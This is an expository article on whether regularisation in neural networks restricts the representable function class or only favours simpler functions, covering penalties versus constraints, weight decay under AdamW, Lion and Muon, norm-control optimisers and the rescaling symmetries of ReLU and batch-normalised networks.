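# Does regularisation restrict the functions a neural network can represent, or only favour simpler ones?

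## Hard constraints, soft preferences and generalisation

Regularisation is a family of machine learning techniques intended to make a model perform better on data it was not trained on. Textbooks often describe it as a limit on what the model can do. Liang's *Deep Learning Basics*, a set of Princeton lecture slides from 2016, presents the classical methods as ways to "constrain hypotheses", which means shrinking the set of functions from which training picks one. On a rival account, regularisation removes no functions from that set and only makes the simpler ones more likely to be chosen. The two accounts imply different answers to practical questions about how to build networks.

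### Networks as sets of functions

A neural network computes a function that depends on a large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. For example, a network might take an image as a list of pixel values, pass them through layers that multiply, add and apply nonlinear functions, and output a score for each of ten kinds of object. The architecture (how many layers, how wide, how they connect) fixes the form of the calculation, and the weights determine which function of that form the network computes. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, treat a network as a class of functions, with each setting of the weights picking out one of them, and learning as the search for a good setting. The set of all functions that an architecture can compute with allowed weights is its function class, or hypothesis class.

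A polynomial shows the same thing at a size that fits on paper:

$$f(x) = w_0 + w_1 x + w_2 x^2 + \dots + w_J x^J$$

Here the coefficients $w_j$ correspond to a network's weights and the order $J$ to its architecture. With $J = 2$, the function class contains parabolas, straight lines and constants. With $J = 15$, it is far larger and still contains all of these, because setting $w_3, \dots, w_{15}$ to zero leaves a polynomial of order 2 or lower.

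Many experiments on this subject use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images, each belonging to one of ten classes such as airplanes, birds or trucks. The training algorithm gets some of the images with their correct labels and adjusts the weights to lower the training loss, a score of how badly the network's outputs match those labels. The training error is the fraction of these images that the network misclassifies. The error on new data, which matters more, is the probability that the network misclassifies a fresh image from the same source. Experimenters can't compute this probability exactly, so they estimate it on images they have held back. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two errors. A small gap doesn't by itself mean that a network is accurate. A network that guesses at random has a gap close to zero because it is wrong about 90% of the time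 on both training and new images.

Suppose now that sixteen measurements scatter around a gentle parabola. A 15th-order polynomial has sixteen coefficients, enough to pass exactly through any sixteen points with different $x$ values, so its training error drops to zero. But to fit the noise, the curve has to swing between the points, and its predictions there can be far off. This is called overfitting. The course notes *Decision Tree Learning*, which follow a chapter of Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*, define a function as overfitting if its class contains another function that does worse on the training examples but better over the whole distribution, as the underlying parabola does here. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, follows a looser but also common usage, in which a model overfits when its generalisation gap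 is large.

The opposite failure is underfitting. If the measurements came from a curve with five bends, no parabola would follow them, however many we collected. Sterkenburg and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. The approximation error is the error that the best function in the class makes on new data. The estimation error is how much worse the function that training selects does than that best one. A small class tends to have a high approximation error. A large class reduces it, but the estimation error can be severe when there is little data.

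### Two things regularisation might do

A learner that simply minimises training error still faces two decisions, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out: which functions to consider in the first place, and how to break ties among those that fit equally well. Regularisation could act on either. Liang's slides write out both forms. Let $L(w)$ be the training loss and $R(w)$ some measure of complexity, for instance the sum of the squared weights. The first form is

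$$\text{minimise } L(w) \quad \text{subject to } R(w) \le r,$$

and the second is

$$\text{minimise } L(w) + \lambda R(w).$$

The first is a hard constraint. It rules some weight settings out altogether, and if none of the permitted settings yields a given function, then no data set, however large and however clear, will make training return that function. The second adds a penalty, with a fixed coefficient $\lambda$ setting its strength, and on its face it expresses a soft preference. Every weight setting stays available at a price. When several functions fit the data about equally well the cheap one wins, and when the data speak strongly enough for an expensive one, the expensive one wins. (Liang, like most textbooks, treats the two forms as equivalent for matching values of $r$ and $\lambda$, a claim that needs some care in deep networks.)

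The slides add a third reading, in which the penalty represents a prior, a probability distribution over the weights that the modeller chooses before seeing any data. A penalty on squared weights corresponds to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. This prior gives some probability to weights of any finite size, so the third reading restates the soft one in terms of probability.

In the polynomial, each setting of the coefficients gives a different function, so ruling out any setting rules out a function. In a network, however, many weight settings can compute the same function. A hard constraint on the weights might therefore exclude many settings without restricting the functions the network can represent.

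The distinction is older than deep learning. As Gordon and desJardins recall in a 1995 survey, Mitchell defined a learner's bias in 1980 as whatever leads it to choose between generalisations, apart from their agreement with the examples. The survey divides bias into representational bias, which lies in what the learner can express, and procedural bias, which lies in how it searches. The names that stuck, restriction bias and preference bias, come from Mitchell's textbook. The slides for its chapter on decision trees, *Decision Tree Learning* (Mitchell, 1997), illustrate preference bias with ID3. This algorithm builds a decision tree, a flowchart of questions that ends in a verdict. In one example, the questions concern outlook, humidity and wind, and the verdict is whether to play tennis. Such trees can express any rule over these attributes, so ID3 excludes none, but it favours short trees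 and trees that put the most informative questions near the top. Another algorithm, candidate elimination, has a restriction bias because in its usual form it considers only rules that join conditions with "and". It cannot learn a rule such as "sunny or calm", whatever examples it sees.

Riddle (1999), in notes on the same book, contrasts ID3, which searches only part of a complete hypothesis space, with candidate elimination, which searches all of an incomplete one. The notes add that one learner can have both biases. The book's first example is restricted to linear functions, and the rule that tunes its parameters adds a preference among them. Both sets of course notes rate preference as generally the better kind of bias to have, because a restricted class may leave out the right answer. But a judgement from 1997 about decision trees does not carry over to deep networks without further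 argument.

### What training can reach

The architecture determines which functions a network can represent, but the function it learns also depends on the training algorithm. Sarkar (2018), in *Deep Learning*, calls the family of functions open to a model its representational capacity, and distinguishes this from its effective capacity, which may be smaller because optimisation is imperfect. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the same point about neural networks, noting that the algorithm may only ever converge on part of the class of functions a network can represent.

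For the polynomial the difference hardly arises, because a formula gives the best-fitting coefficients directly. Networks have no such formula, so training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. This is gradient descent, and its stochastic form uses only a small batch of examples for each step. These steps may never reach some weight settings. So if a network never returns a certain function, the architecture or a constraint may exclude it, the procedure may rank it low, or the optimiser may be unable to reach it. Much of the difficulty in the experimental literature comes from distinguishing these explanations.

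### Three polynomials

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, used the polynomial to set restriction and preference side by side. One model is of 2nd order, a hard constraint. Another is of 15th order and free. The last is also of 15th order, but its loss carries a penalty that grows with the order of the coefficient:

$$L(w) = -\log p(y \mid f(x,w)) + \sum_{j} \gamma^{j} w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

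The first term measures fit; with Gaussian noise it amounts to the squared error divided by twice the noise variance. The second term is the penalty. With $\gamma = 2$, for example, a coefficient of 0.5 on $x$ adds 0.5 to the penalty, and the same coefficient on $x^{15}$ adds 8,192. The penalised model has the same function class as the unpenalised one, because any set of coefficients has a finite penalty, but it uses high-order terms only when they improve the fit enough to outweigh the added penalty.

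Wilson argues that if the data lie on a straight line, many settings of the coefficients fit them perfectly, and the model will choose the line because it has the smallest penalty. With few points, this is only approximately true. Suppose there are two points, (0, 0) and (1, 1), and again let $\gamma = 2$. The line $f(x) = x$ has a penalty of 2. Spreading the slope over all the orders, with about a half on $x$, a quarter on $x^2$, an eighth on $x^3$ and so on, also fits both points and has a penalty of about 1. The model therefore chooses a curve that sags gently below the line, with a value of a third at $x = 0.5$ instead of a half. A larger $\gamma$ or more data straightens the curve. Once there are sixteen distinct points on the line, the line is the only polynomial of order 15 or lower that passes through them all. A soft preference therefore does not guarantee the simple answer, and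 what counts as simple depends on how the modeller wrote the penalty.

Wilson fitted all three models to data from three target functions of differing complexity, varied the number of training points, and averaged test performance over 100 fits. The penalised polynomial did as well as the other two or better at every data size and on every target. It matched models with hard constraints on small data sets and relatively unconstrained models on large ones.

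The form of the loss explains much of this. The fit term adds up over the data points while the penalty stays where it is, so the penalty dominates when there are ten points and scarcely matters when there are ten thousand. The hard constraint on the 2nd-order model never relaxes in this way. (The fading does depend on the bookkeeping. Liang's slides average the loss over the examples, and with an averaged loss a fixed coefficient keeps its relative weight however much data arrives.)

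The comparison is suggestive but limited evidence about regularisation in general, because it covers only three one-dimensional problems and the ranking, with low orders first, evidently suited the targets. Had the target been $x^{15}$ alone, the true function would have been among those penalised most heavily for their size, and the model would have needed far more data to learn it. The shape of the penalty matters too. Wilson recalls a well-known demonstration in Bishop's 2006 textbook, in which a Bayesian criterion (the probability that a model's prior assigns to the training data) favours a polynomial of middling order over one of high order. Wilson attributes this to the prior, which treated all the coefficients alike; with a prior that tightened as the order rose, the same criterion could have favoured an arbitrarily high order. This matters for neural networks because the most common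 penalty also treats all the weights alike, and the weights, unlike polynomial coefficients, are not labelled by order.

### The methods in use

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. In Liang's notation the update is

$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\alpha)\,w - \eta \nabla L(w),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\alpha$ the strength of the decay and $\nabla L(w)$ the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, each weight loses a thousandth of its value per step before the data have their say. For plain gradient descent this is the same as a penalty on squared weights.

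Dropout, which *Generalization in Deep Learning* credits to a 2014 paper by Srivastava and colleagues, switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, so that no unit can depend on any other being present. Early stopping ends training before the loss is as low as it could go. The usual rule, according to the same chapter, is to check the error on held-out data after each pass through the training set and stop once it has failed to improve by some small amount for several passes. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as a mirrored or slightly shifted photograph of a dog, still labelled "dog".

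Convolution is part of the architecture, so it is not a regulariser in the usual sense, but people use it for much the same reason. A convolutional layer applies the same weights to a small window at every position in an image, so when the image shifts, the layer's output shifts with it. This property is called translation equivariance.

### What hangs on the answer

Classical learning theory bounds the generalisation gap by the capacity of the function class, roughly its ability to fit arbitrary labels. Regularisation fits that theory if it makes the class smaller. In the classical analysis of weight decay, as *Generalization in Deep Learning* describes it, the penalty keeps the weights so small that the model can no longer fit arbitrary labels. If the regularisers used in deep learning don't shrink the class, that explanation fails, and a theory of which functions training favours is needed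 instead. Wilson holds that suitable theories have existed for decades. Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt this. They argue that the classical theorems connect good generalisation with the simplicity of a class, and that no such theorem supports a preference for simple individual functions.

The answer also affects the choice of network size. Someone who thinks overfitting comes from having too many functions available will either restrict a larger network more tightly or avoid using one. If they instead think generalisation depends on how the available functions are ranked, they can enlarge the network freely as long as the ranking still holds, which experiments can check.

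An engineer who knows that a dog is a dog wherever it appears in a picture can build that knowledge into the network with convolution. Wilson describes a softer, though naive, alternative, which starts with a network in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. Training then penalises the weights that a convolutional network would lack, along with any differences between weights that it would force to be equal. Wilson argues that restriction biases "are not only unnecessary, they are arguably undesirable", because real data may obey a symmetry only roughly. In photographs, for example, the sky is usually at the top, so position carries some information, which is harder to use in layers that must treat every position alike. The softer network can learn this exception, but it has many more weights to store and train, and it has to learn from the data a regularity that the engineer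 already knew.

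## When a penalty and a constraint give the same solution

Liang derives the equivalence of constraints and penalties in a few lines. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, describe weight decay as equivalent to confining the weights to a ball whose radius is set by the amount of decay. The equivalence always holds in one direction, but the other direction requires a condition that deep networks don't meet, so the distinction between restricting and preferring is more than a matter of notation. The radius also depends on the data, which the usual statement leaves out.

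### From the penalty to the ball

With the sum of the squared weights as the measure of complexity, the penalised and constrained problems become

$$\min_w\; L(w) + \lambda \|w\|^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_w\; L(w) \;\;\text{subject to}\;\; \|w\| \le r,$$

where $\|w\|$ is the Euclidean norm, the square root of that sum. The permitted weights in the constrained problem form a ball of radius $r$ around zero.

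Suppose $\hat w$ minimises the penalised loss, and let $r = \|\hat w\|$. For any weights $w$ in the ball of that radius,

$$L(w) + \lambda\|w\|^2 \ge L(\hat w) + \lambda r^2, \quad\text{so}\quad L(w) \ge L(\hat w) + \lambda\,(r^2 - \|w\|^2) \ge L(\hat w).$$

No weights in the ball have a lower training loss than $\hat w$, so $\hat w$ also solves the constrained problem. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of $L$, so it applies to any network. It also works for local minima if we restrict $w$ to weights near $\hat w$, which is useful because we don't expect network training to find the global minimum.

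However, this radius is known only once the penalised problem has been solved. Suppose a single weight has loss $(w-a)^2$, where $a$ comes from the data, and we add the penalty $w^2$. Setting the derivative $2(w-a) + 2w$ to zero gives $w = a/2$, so the matching radius is 1 when $a = 2$ and 3 when $a = 6$. Any value of $w$ is the solution for the data set with $a = 2w$, so fixing the coefficient rules out no value in advance. But if we instead restrict $w$ to a ball of radius 1 chosen beforehand, the solution is $w = 1$ in both cases, and would still be 1 if $a were a million. To get the same solutions from a penalty, we would have to reset its coefficient to $a/r - 1$ for each data set, where $r$ is the ball's radius. With $r = 1$, the coefficient is 1 when $a = 2$ and 5 when $a = 6$.

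Classical learning theory requires a function class that is fixed before the data arrive, and a fixed coefficient does not supply one in this example. With some losses, a fixed coefficient does set a looser limit on the weights. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. With all its weights at zero, a network gives ten classes equal probability, so its average loss is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ whatever the labels are. The penalty is then zero, so the minimum of the penalised loss is at most 2.3. Cross-entropy is never negative, so the minimiser must satisfy $\lambda\|w\|^2 \le 2.3$, and with $\lambda = 0.001$ its norm is at most 48. The ball of that radius is fixed in advance, but the data still determine where inside it the solution falls, and hence the radius at which the penalty and the constraint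 give the same solution.

### Back from the ball to the penalty

Now start from a given radius and look for a coefficient that reproduces the constrained solution. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper they have since revised, state the condition under which this works. Write the constraint as $g(w) \le \epsilon$; for the ball, $g(w) = \|w\|^2$ and $\epsilon = r^2$. Suppose $L$ and $g$ are both convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below the graph. Suppose also that the solution $w^*$ has a Lagrange multiplier, a number $\lambda^* \ge 0$ at which the slopes of the loss and the constraint cancel:

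$$\nabla L(w^*) + \lambda^* \nabla g(w^*) = 0.$$

Then $w^*$ minimises $L + \lambda^* g$, because a sum of convex functions is convex, and a point where a convex function has zero gradient is a global minimum. The argument applies to linear and logistic regression, but not to networks with hidden layers, whose losses are not convex in the weights.

Liang's slides do not state convexity as a condition. Liang finds the constrained solution by maximising over the multiplier for each $w$ and then minimising over $w$. Liang then fixes the multiplier at its best value and assumes that the same $w$ minimises the resulting objective. This assumption can fail without convexity.

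Ramirez and colleagues show the failure with an example adapted from Degrave and Korshunova. The task is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le \epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The cosine falls as $x$ grows, so the solution is the largest permitted value, $x^* = \arcsin \epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ this is about 0.52. The penalised version minimises

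$$\cos x + c \sin x,$$

which curves downward over the whole interval for every $c \ge 0$, so its minimum lies at one end or the other. The value is 1 at $x = 0$ and $c$ at $x = \pi/2$. If $c$ is below 1, the penalised answer is $\pi/2$, where the sine is 1 and violates the constraint. Above 1 the answer jumps to 0, which satisfies the constraint with room to spare and has the worst possible cosine. No coefficient gives 0.52. The Lagrange multiplier for $\epsilon = 0.5$ is about 0.58, and with that coefficient the penalised objective is indeed flat at 0.52, but the flat point is its maximum.

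The gap in the sine and cosine example also appears with weight decay in a very small deep network. Suppose the network computes $f(x) = w_1 w_2 w_3 x$, with three layers of one unit each, and the data have a slope of 1, so that the loss is $(1 - w_1 w_2 w_3)^2$. If the weights must stay inside a ball of radius 1, the loss is lowest when all three are $1/\sqrt{3}$, which gives a slope of about 0.19. Under a penalty on the squared weights, a coefficient above roughly 0.40 makes all the weights zero. Just below that value the best slope jumps to slightly more than a half, and it rises towards 1 as the coefficient falls. No coefficient makes a slope between 0 and a half optimal, because when three small weights are multiplied together, increasing them slightly adds more to the penalty than it takes off the loss.

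Zero weights are also a local minimum here for every positive coefficient, so training that starts close to zero can get stuck there. Liang gives this kind of trap as one reason to prefer the hard constraint. The penalty can still return the slope of 0.19 on other data, for example with a coefficient of about 0.06 if the best-fitting slope is 0.3. It therefore skips some functions on some data sets without removing them from the function class.

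### The case for constraints

Ramirez and colleagues conclude that people who have a real requirement should impose it as a constraint. Besides the mathematical mismatch, they point to the training needed to find a suitable coefficient. In one experiment they wanted a small image classifier to use at most half of its weights, to within a percentage point. A coefficient of 0.001 left 84.5% of the weights active and a coefficient of 1 left 25.3%. Narrowing the range took seven complete training runs and ended at a coefficient of 0.221, which left 50.5% active.

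In another example, a linear classifier had to assign one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried penalty coefficients across six orders of magnitude, and none gave 70%. At a coefficient of 1 the average was 54%, and at 2.15 it was 75%, with accuracy down to 74%. They concede that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well have found a working penalty. They also tried the Lagrangian approach, which raises the coefficient during training while the model violates the constraint and lowers it while there is slack. It reached 70% for 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried, with 84% accuracy. On the cosine problem, however, the plain version of this approach oscillates or stops at an end of the interval, and it needs damping to reach the right answer.

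Their last reason is accountability. An outsider can check a limit such as "at most 2% unsafe responses", whereas lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes the same requirement but looks like routine tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt regularisers from this advice, along with soft preferences and quantities that have no natural threshold, because a hard limit would impose a sharper cutoff than the problem warrants. They add that constrained problems can be difficult to solve, and that a constraint satisfied on training data may not hold on new data. The exemption mostly covers weight decay, since people who use it want better predictions and seldom need the weights to have a particular norm.

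### Decay that acts as a wall

Weight decay matches a penalty on the squared weights only under plain gradient descent, and most large networks now train with other optimisers. Adam, the best known, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so that weights with large and small gradients move by similar amounts. If the penalty is part of the loss, its gradient goes through the same division and no longer shrinks every weight by the same fraction. AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter published in 2019, therefore applies the shrinkage separately. This is decoupled weight decay:

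$$w_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta\,u_t.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate (the step size), $u_t$ is the optimiser's update and $\lambda$ is now the decay coefficient. When $u_t$ is the gradient, the decay is still a soft penalty, so a strong enough gradient can push the weights arbitrarily far.

If the optimiser caps the size of its updates at 1, the outcome changes. Assume that $\eta\lambda$ is less than 1. The size of the new weights is then at most $(1-\eta\lambda)\|w_t\| + \eta$, and subtracting $1/\lambda$ from both sides gives

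$$\|w_{t+1}\| - \frac{1}{\lambda} \;\le\; (1 - \eta\lambda)\left(\|w_t\| - \frac{1}{\lambda}\right).$$

Each step multiplies any excess over $1/\lambda$ by at most $1 - \eta\lambda$, and weights within the limit stay there. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the limit is 10. At that size, the decay removes $\eta \times 0.1 \times 10 = \eta$ per step, which is the most an update can add. If $\eta = 0.001$, an excess halves within about 7,000 steps.

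Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove this bound for any norm and any sequence of updates no larger than 1, even if the updates are noisy or don't lower the loss. The bound doesn't depend on the data either, so $\lambda$ alone fixes the region in advance. This wasn't true of the ordinary penalty in the example with one weight.

The two kinds of decay give different results on the same example, the loss $(w-a)^2$. Let the update be the sign of the gradient, $+1$ or $-1$, and let $\lambda = 0.1$. With small steps, training ends very near 2 when $a = 2$, near 6 when $a = 6$, and near 10 when $a = 50$. The penalty $w^2$ gave half of $a$ each time. So a penalty pulls every solution toward zero, while decay with capped updates leaves solutions inside the limit, here 10, almost unchanged and stops the rest at that limit.

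When the update is always the steepest step of size 1, Xie and Li show that the rule coincides with a method from 1956 for constrained problems, the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. The update can be rewritten as

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t + \eta\lambda\left(-\frac{u_t}{\lambda}\right),$$

a weighted average of the current weights and a point on the edge of the region. An average of two points in a ball stays in the ball.

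### Lion, AdamW and Muon

The region the weights stay in depends on how an optimiser measures the size of its updates. Lion uses only the sign of a running average of gradients, so each weight's update is $+1$ or $-1$. The limit therefore applies to each weight separately, and the region is a box in which no weight exceeds $1/\lambda$ in absolute value (a bound on the max-norm, the largest absolute entry). *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues, proves that Lion minimises the original loss within this box. When the weights are outside the box, their distance to it shrinks exponentially. Once they are inside, an energy-like quantity can only fall, and its minima are those of the constrained problem.

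They also trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with $\lambda = 10$, and within about 200 steps all the weights were between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. When they varied $\lambda$, the final training loss began to rise only beyond about 0.56. This is consistent with a constraint, which doesn't raise the loss until it excludes the solution that training would otherwise reach.

For AdamW the guarantee is weaker, because a single Adam update can be larger than 1. Its size depends on $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, which control how quickly the influence of past gradients and past squared gradients fades. Xie and Li prove that if the weights converge, their limit is a KKT point of the problem with the same box as Lion's, provided that $\beta_1 \le \beta_2$, training uses the whole data set at every step, and the learning rates never increase and have an infinite sum. A KKT point satisfies the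 first-order conditions for a constrained minimum, but it may not be a minimum if the loss is non-convex. Xie and Li also give an example with $\beta_1 > \beta_2$ in which the weights settle outside the box.

They tested the prediction on a two-layer language model, training on all the data at once with $\lambda$ set to 1 and 2. The largest weight stayed within the limit when $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ were both 0.99, both 0.999, or 0.9 and 0.95, but exceeded it at the default values of 0.9 and 0.999. According to their analysis, when $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ differ, the bound requires $\eta\lambda$ to be much smaller than $1-\beta_2$. At the default values, $1-\beta_2$ was 0.001 and $\eta\lambda$ was at least three times that. The default optimiser can therefore let weights exceed the limit, although a smaller learning rate or weaker decay brings its behaviour closer to the theory.

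Muon, a more recent optimiser, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. A matrix stretches vectors by different factors in different directions, and the largest of these factors is its spectral norm. Muon averages the gradients into a matrix and sets all its non-zero stretch factors to 1, so the update has a spectral norm of 1. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) shows that decoupled decay keeps each weight matrix's spectral norm within $1/\lambda$ in the long run. At $\lambda = 0.1$, this means no layer's matrix can stretch a vector more than tenfold. The paper also proves convergence to KKT points, which Xie and Li had to assume for AdamW, and its proof allows for noise from small batches. The proof requires a smooth loss, noise of limited variance, and learning rates that keep shrinking at a suitable pace over an infinite run, while real training runs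 are finite.

The same $\lambda$ therefore sets different limits in different optimisers. *LionMuon* (2026), which alternates Lion and Muon steps, notes that Muon's region lies inside Lion's. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with every entry equal to 10 is just inside Lion's region, but its spectral norm is 10,000, a thousand times Muon's limit. One widely used version of Muon also multiplies the update by 0.2 times the square root of the matrix's longer side. For a side of 4,096, that factor is 12.8, which raises the limit from 10 to 128.

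### Whether the weights reach the wall

A constraint has no effect on the solution if the weights never reach it. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) shows that the weights stay within three quarters of the limit if they start within half of it and $\eta\lambda$ is at most $1/(2K)$, where $K$ is the number of training steps. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and 10,000 steps, any learning rate up to 0.0005 meets the condition on $\eta\lambda$.

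Longer runs may not reach the wall either, because noise makes successive updates partly cancel. Chou (2025), in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, works out the typical size of the weights on the assumption that updates eventually become independent of them. Each step then multiplies the expected squared norm by $(1-\eta\lambda)^2$ and adds $\eta^2 C$, where $C$ is the average squared length of an update. The two effects balance when

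$$\mathbb{E}\,\|w\|^2 \approx \frac{\eta\, C}{2\lambda}.$$

If each weight receives independent updates of size 1, its typical size is about $\sqrt{\eta/2\lambda}$. For $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, that is 0.07, while the limit is $1/\lambda = 10$. Momentum, which averages gradients over recent steps, makes successive updates more similar, and Chou's correction for a common amount of momentum raises the estimate to about 0.3. To approach 10, a weight would need updates in the same direction at nearly every step for tens of thousands of steps. Xie and Li likewise expect noisy gradients to keep AdamW's weights from reaching $1/\lambda$, especially when $\beta_2$ is close to 1.

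So decoupled decay can impose a hard limit on the weights even though its main effect is to favour smaller ones. The limit depends only on $\lambda$, but the size at which weights typically settle also depends on the learning rate and on how consistent the gradients are. Anyone who attributes good generalisation to the limit has to show that it was active in that run.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) propose cautious weight decay, which imposes no limit on the weights. It shrinks a weight only when the optimiser's own update is also moving it towards zero, so the decay never works against reducing the loss. They prove, for idealised versions of several optimisers, that training still moves towards points where the original loss is flat, and then along the set of such points towards smaller weights. The decay therefore acts almost purely as a tie-break between solutions that fit equally well.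 With AdamW, Lion and Muon, it generally gave language models of 338 million to 2 billion weights a lower loss on held-out text than standard decay did. This suggests that the benefit of decay doesn't depend on imposing a limit on the weights.

### Fixing the norm directly

Other researchers have gone the opposite way and made the constraint explicit. Loshchilov (2023), in *Weight Norm Control*, points out that ordinary decay pulls the norm of the weights towards a target of zero, and that nothing requires the target to be zero. The proposed rule is

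$$w \leftarrow w - k\left(1 - \frac{r\,\|w_0\|}{\|w\|}\right) w,$$

where $w_0$ holds the initial weights, $r$ is the target norm as a multiple of the initial one, and $k$ is the strength of the pull. Setting $r = 0$ recovers weight decay. With $k = 1$, each step restores the target norm exactly, a hard constraint, while a small $k$ allows some drift. Unlike a cap, which permits anything inside a ball, this keeps the weights on or near its surface.

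Loshchilov compared the rule with AdamW on a language model of 124 million weights. In two runs that ended at the same norm, the validation loss was 2.884 with norm control and 2.902 with ordinary decay, so the final norm can't account for the difference. AdamW needed about twice as many steps to reach 2.88. Loshchilov suspects that AdamW is less efficient because it lets the weights grow and then shrinks them again.

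Hyperball, introduced by Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, keeps the norm of each weight matrix exactly at its initial value by taking a step of fixed length and then rescaling the matrix. On language models with 1.2 billion weights, AdamW would have needed 20–30% more training text to match Muon with Hyperball, but only about 10% more to match Muon with ordinary weight decay. *Quantization-Aware Pre-Training with Constrained Empirical Weight Distribution* (2026) describes optimisers of this family as turning a soft penalty on the norm into a hard constraint. The paper counts it as an advantage that they replace the decay coefficient, which usually takes compute-intensive trial runs to choose, with a radius that theory can supply.

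Wen and colleagues attribute these results mainly to how fast the weight matrices turn during training, rather than to a restriction on the network. Modern language models contain normalisation layers, which rescale signals to a standard size, so the overall scale of many of their matrices has little effect on the output. Where an adjustable factor in a normalisation layer can make up for the scale, fixing the norm removes no functions. The norm does affect how fast a matrix turns, because an update of a given length turns a large matrix through a smaller angle than a small one. On their account, ordinary decay works mainly by letting the norm settle at a level that gives a suitable turning rate, and Hyperball sets that rate directly. *HyperTransfer* (2026) also starts from the puzzle that removing a direction which makes no difference to the function can still change the course of training.

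## What a limit on the weights does to the functions a network can express

A limit on the weights removes a function only if every weight setting that computes the function breaks the limit. A polynomial has only one set of coefficients, but many weight settings can give a network the same function, and some of them may have small weights. The effect of a limit therefore depends on the architecture. It also depends on how the output is used, because in regression the output is the prediction, while a classifier's prediction depends only on which output is largest.

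### Rescaling the layers

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a common nonlinear function in networks. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so halving its input halves its output. Take a network with three layers of weights and no biases (constants added at each unit):

$$f(x) = W_3\,\sigma(W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)),$$

where $\sigma$ applies the ReLU to every entry. If we halve all the weights, each layer contributes a factor of a half and the output falls to an eighth. An image that scored 16 for "dog" and 8 for "cat" now scores 2 and 1, and the verdict is still "dog". Further halving brings the weights inside any ball around zero. A norm limit, however tight, therefore excludes no classifier that this architecture can represent.

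With biases, the argument needs more care. The second layer's bias joins a sum that has already shrunk twice, so it has to shrink twice as well. For a scaling factor $c$, the rule for layer $k$ is

$$W_k \to c\,W_k, \qquad b_k \to c^k\, b_k.$$

With $c = 1/2$, the biases of the three layers fall to a half, a quarter and an eighth of their original values. If we halved them all, the last bias would be four times too large for the rest of the network and could change the network's classification. Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022) give the two-layer version of this rule in *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*. Since the biases shrink at least as fast as the weights, the conclusion also holds for a limit that includes the biases.

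The limit does restrict the size of the output. Without biases, a total norm of $r$ keeps the output of the three-layer network to at most $(r/\sqrt{3})^3$ times the length of the input. For $r = 1$ that factor is 0.19, the slope that the three-weight network reached in the example of weight decay and the ball. In classification, the limit restricts the margin (the gap between the highest and second-highest scores) and therefore the confidence. With two classes, a gap of 8 corresponds to a probability of 99.97% for the more likely class, and a gap of 1 to 73%. A hospital that refers every scan below 90% to a doctor would refer a scan with a gap of 1 but not one with a gap of 8, even if the most likely diagnosis is the same.

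Residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its result, can break the argument. Kunin and colleagues discuss a small example,

$$f(x) = \sum_j w_j\,\sigma\Big(\sum_i v_{ji}x_i + x_j\Big),$$

in which the added $x_j$ has no weight to shrink. Scaling the outer weights $w_j$ still only rescales the output, but scaling the inner weights $v_{ji}$ changes the function. Suppose there are two inputs and a limit keeps every inner weight between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. At the points $(-1,-1)$ and $(-1,-2)$ all the hidden units then output zero, so the network cannot put the two points in different classes. With inner weights of 2 or 3 it can. In a residual network without normalisation, a tight limit does remove classifiers.

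### Layers that ignore the scale of their weights

Batch normalisation, common in image networks, standardises each unit's weighted sum over a batch of examples:

$$y = \sigma\left(\gamma\,\frac{w\cdot x - \mu}{s} + \beta\right).$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of $w \cdot x$ over the batch, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned gain and shift. Doubling $w$ doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the output stays the same. Van Laarhoven (2017) pointed out in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* that a penalty on $w$ therefore does not make the function simpler. The penalised problem has no solution in these weights, because halving $w$ always lowers the penalty and never changes the loss.

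Weight decay still affects training, because an update turns shorter weights further. The gradient also grows as $w$ shrinks, in proportion to $1/\|w\|$. Together these give an effective learning rate of

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\eta}{\|w\|^2}.$$

At $\eta = 0.1$ and a norm of 10, this is 0.001, and if decay halves the norm it becomes 0.004. Without decay it falls towards zero. Changing the length of $w$ leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient is perpendicular to $w$, and by Pythagoras's theorem every gradient step makes $w$ longer. In van Laarhoven's simple model of noisy training, growth and decay balance at a norm proportional to $(\eta/\lambda)^{1/4}$, where $\lambda$ is the decay coefficient. The effective learning rate is then proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. (The paper prints $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, which doesn't follow from its own formulas.)

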